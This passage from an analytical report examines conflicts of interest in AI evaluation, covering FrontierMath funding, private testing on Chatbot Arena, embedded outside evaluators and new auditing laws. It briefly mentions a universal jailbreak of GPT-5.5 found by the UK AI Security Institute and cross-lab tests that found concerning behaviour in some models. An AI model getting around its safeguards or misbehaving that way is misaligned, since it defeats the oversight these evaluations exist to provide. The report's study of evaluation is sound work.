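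A developer's employees may also hesitate to help outsiders. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Other models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded it. In January 2025 Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the statements and solutions of all but a 50-problem holdout set.

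In an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one of Epoch's contractors complained that Epoch had not told contributors about the funding. The contractor wrote that most people thought the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said OpenAI's contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used any FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

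A developer with the answers could raise its score without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems, fewer than OpenAI had first reported. The gap does not show that the first score was dishonest, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version, possibly with better tools and more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

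Epoch AI promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access. By 2026 it stated on the FrontierMath page that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it. Readers can now allow for the conflict of interest, but OpenAI still has an advantage over its competitors.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes how a user enters a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then converts the votes into a score for each model.

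*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena and withhold the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

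Private testing can inflate scores in the same way that ratings shopping inflates ratings. If 27 versions are equally good and the error in each score has a standard deviation of five points, the highest score will be about ten points too high on average.

The organisers replied that they had announced their policy on private testing in 2024 and published a score only for the version a developer released. They also pointed out that votes kept arriving after release. New votes would gradually reduce the ten-point error, and a score based only on new votes would remove it. But a developer that tests many different versions can still find the one that voters like best, which may not be the most useful or accurate.

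Meta had also advertised the score of an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version it released ranked far lower. Meta said it experimented with many custom versions. The organisers said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they updated their policies. Private testing continued after the study. In 2025 the organisers formed a company that sells evaluations to developers, so the site has a financial interest in keeping them as customers.

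### Which errors help a developer

A high score can help a developer sell a model, and a low score on a dangerous skill can help justify its release. But some skills are both commercially valuable and dangerous. A model that writes excellent software is attractive to customers and may also be better at attacking computers. A developer might even welcome a high score on a dangerous skill as proof of technical leadership.

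Before they see the results, researchers should decide which kind of error would help the developer. Otherwise they could interpret an error in either direction as favouring the developer.

### Applying the five tests

The five tests from the dispute over credit ratings also work for AI evaluations, but much of the necessary evidence is private.

| Test | Data that exist | Data outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|
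| Do the errors favour the developer? | Corrected benchmarks and repeat tests of released models | Unpublished scores and withheld tests of dangerous skills |
| Do the conclusions go beyond the results? | Outside reviews of some developers' reports | Drafts, redacted passages and test plans written before the results |
| Do important clients get better results? | Some customer lists and announced partnerships | Fees, contracts and each evaluator's results for every client |
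| Did testers with a different stake disagree? | Tests by governments and rival developers | Results for the same version under the same conditions |
| Did the developer act on bad news? | Incident reports and announced fixes | When managers learned of the problem and why they acted as they did |

The known errors do not all favour developers. Mistakes in FrontierMath problems made models look weaker, while the difference between o3's two scores favoured OpenAI. A few famous cases are not enough to establish a general pattern, especially when developers can keep failed tests private.

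In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk. METR had concerns about the sample size and questions of a survey on how people used the model, which was part of Anthropic's evidence. The review does not establish why the argument was weak, but it shows that an evaluator that depends on developers for access can still publish serious criticism.

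Favouritism towards clients is harder to identify. Bansal and Maini point out that Scale AI, which ranks models, also lists developers such as OpenAI and Cohere as customers. They used two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude, to simulate the human experts at two such companies. They trained one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had both judges compare the copies. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 50.7% of cases, while Claude preferred that copy in only 39.1%. Neither judge had a commercial reason to favour either copy, so an evaluator that also sells training data could favour its customers' models without intending to, because those models had learned its experts' preferences.

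Rivals that evaluate a model have different interests from its developer. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A company's praise for a competitor's product is more credible than praise for its own. However, each company knew the other was testing its models, so both had a reason to be polite.

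OpenAI's response to a problem with GPT-5.5 shows why a developer's announcement of a fix is incomplete evidence that the fix works. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so it could not confirm whether the fix worked.

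### One low danger score and two explanations

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to test a model on 100 cyberattack tasks. The developer's policy requires extra safeguards if the model solves at least 50. The evaluator reports that it solves 40, and the developer releases the model. A year later, another team with much better tools finds that the same model can solve 60.

The first score might be an honest error. The evaluator may have used the standard tools of the time, and any competent tester using them would have got 40.

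A conflict of interest could have lowered the score in at least two ways. The evaluator might have found that the model solved 52 tasks, then marked 12 borderline successes as failures because it wanted to keep its client. Or it might have tested the model with two sets of tools, got scores of 55 and 40, and reported the lower one because the developer preferred it.

A second evaluator, paid from another source, could help separate these explanations by repeating the test without knowing the first score. The table shows what the second evaluator should find under each explanation, ignoring random variation.

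| Second evaluator's method | Honest error | Biased marking | Biased choice of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first evaluator's tools | 40 | 52 | 40 |
| Chooses its own tools | 40 | 52 | 55 |

Repeating the evaluation exactly would not reveal the biased choice of tools, because the second evaluator would use the same ones. The second evaluator also needs to design its own test. The developer should give it the same version of the model, the same access and the same amount of time.

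One repeat would not be enough. If the model had an independent 40% chance of solving each task, two tests run honestly would differ by at least 12 points about one time in ten. The second evaluator might also be more skilled. A stronger study would test 20 models twice each, once at the developer's expense and once at an independent fund's, with evaluators assigned at random. Chance would then add a standard error of only about 1.5 points to the average difference. If danger scores averaged five points lower in the tests that developers paid for, honest error would be an unlikely explanation.

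This resembles comparing the two departments of a rating agency, but random assignment would remove differences in skill. The main obstacle is that only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

### Disclosure and independent auditors

Disclosure helps readers judge a conflict of interest, but evaluation reports have rarely provided it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluation covered, but 0.15 for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports gave any information on selection and pay, and all three came from developers. The scores measure only reporting, so they cannot show how often conflicts changed results.

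In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose stronger protections against conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. But even an independent auditor can use a bad test. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods and see more confidential information, but they think auditors cannot yet reach the level of assurance needed to rule out serious deception by a developer.

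Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund to stop developers from choosing the evaluators they pay. Developers would pay a compulsory fee, and a separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. The plan resembles the Senate's abandoned proposal for a public board to assign rating agencies. The fund would weaken evaluators' incentive to please developers, but evaluators would still need valid tests and access to the model. Kalkar and colleagues therefore also propose an arbitrator with power to settle disputes over access. The fund would need legislation because a developer could withdraw from a voluntary one.

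### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedding outside evaluators in an AI company mainly addresses their lack of access. Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October 2026, with access close to that of its own risk staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can redact only narrow categories of information that it fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly.

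Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot choose whether to have a regulator.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have much less than the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three employees OpenAI fired in October also criticised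 the terms. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.

### New laws and the White House accord

By early December 2026, US states had passed several laws on AI auditing, but the main requirements had not yet taken effect.

| Measure | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026; lets qualified evaluators obtain state approval | Developers do not have to hire one |
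| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026; AI auditors must register by 2029 | Registration alone does not give auditors access to models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; large developers need yearly outside audits from 2028 | The law does not specify who approves auditors |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December | Voluntary, with no formal enforcement |

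According to Kalkar and colleagues, California's approval scheme addresses the quality and independence of evaluators, while Illinois requires developers to use auditors who are competent and "financially independent" of the developers. Much will depend on what "financially independent" means in practice, since a developer that hires its own auditor would still be a paying client.

Connecticut's pilot scheme creates a different incentive by letting companies that pass an approved evaluation use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A lenient evaluator could therefore offer companies an easier way to get this evidence, much as a lenient rating agency could offer banks lower capital requirements.

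The White House accord covers both weak controls and conflicts of interest. Six companies agreed to monitor their models, create internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have independent board committees review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord lacks formal enforcement. On 3 December the companies set a target of 31 January 2027 for the first board committee meetings, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the companies will hire the auditors themselves, the accord leaves the main conflict of interest in place.

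### Insufficient evidence as a finding

Kalkar and colleagues propose letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid finding. Suppose a developer has records of 100 trials of a safeguard, including 20 failures, but shows the evaluator only the 60 most favourable. An evaluator that must choose between "pass" and "fail" may pass a safeguard that fails a fifth of the time. With a third option, it can report that the missing records prevent a conclusion.

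The proposal would also help when the developer has hidden nothing but no reliable test exists. An honest evaluator could then admit that the method is too weak, instead of drawing a firm conclusion from a doubtful score. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to state what they could not assess and why, so that readers can tell whether the developer refused access or the science was inadequate.

A finding of insufficient evidence would have little effect if developers could ignore it. A developer that expected to fail might withhold records to get that finding instead. A regulator could remove this incentive by requiring the same extra safeguards for a dangerous capability whether the model failed the test or the evaluator could not reach a conclusion.
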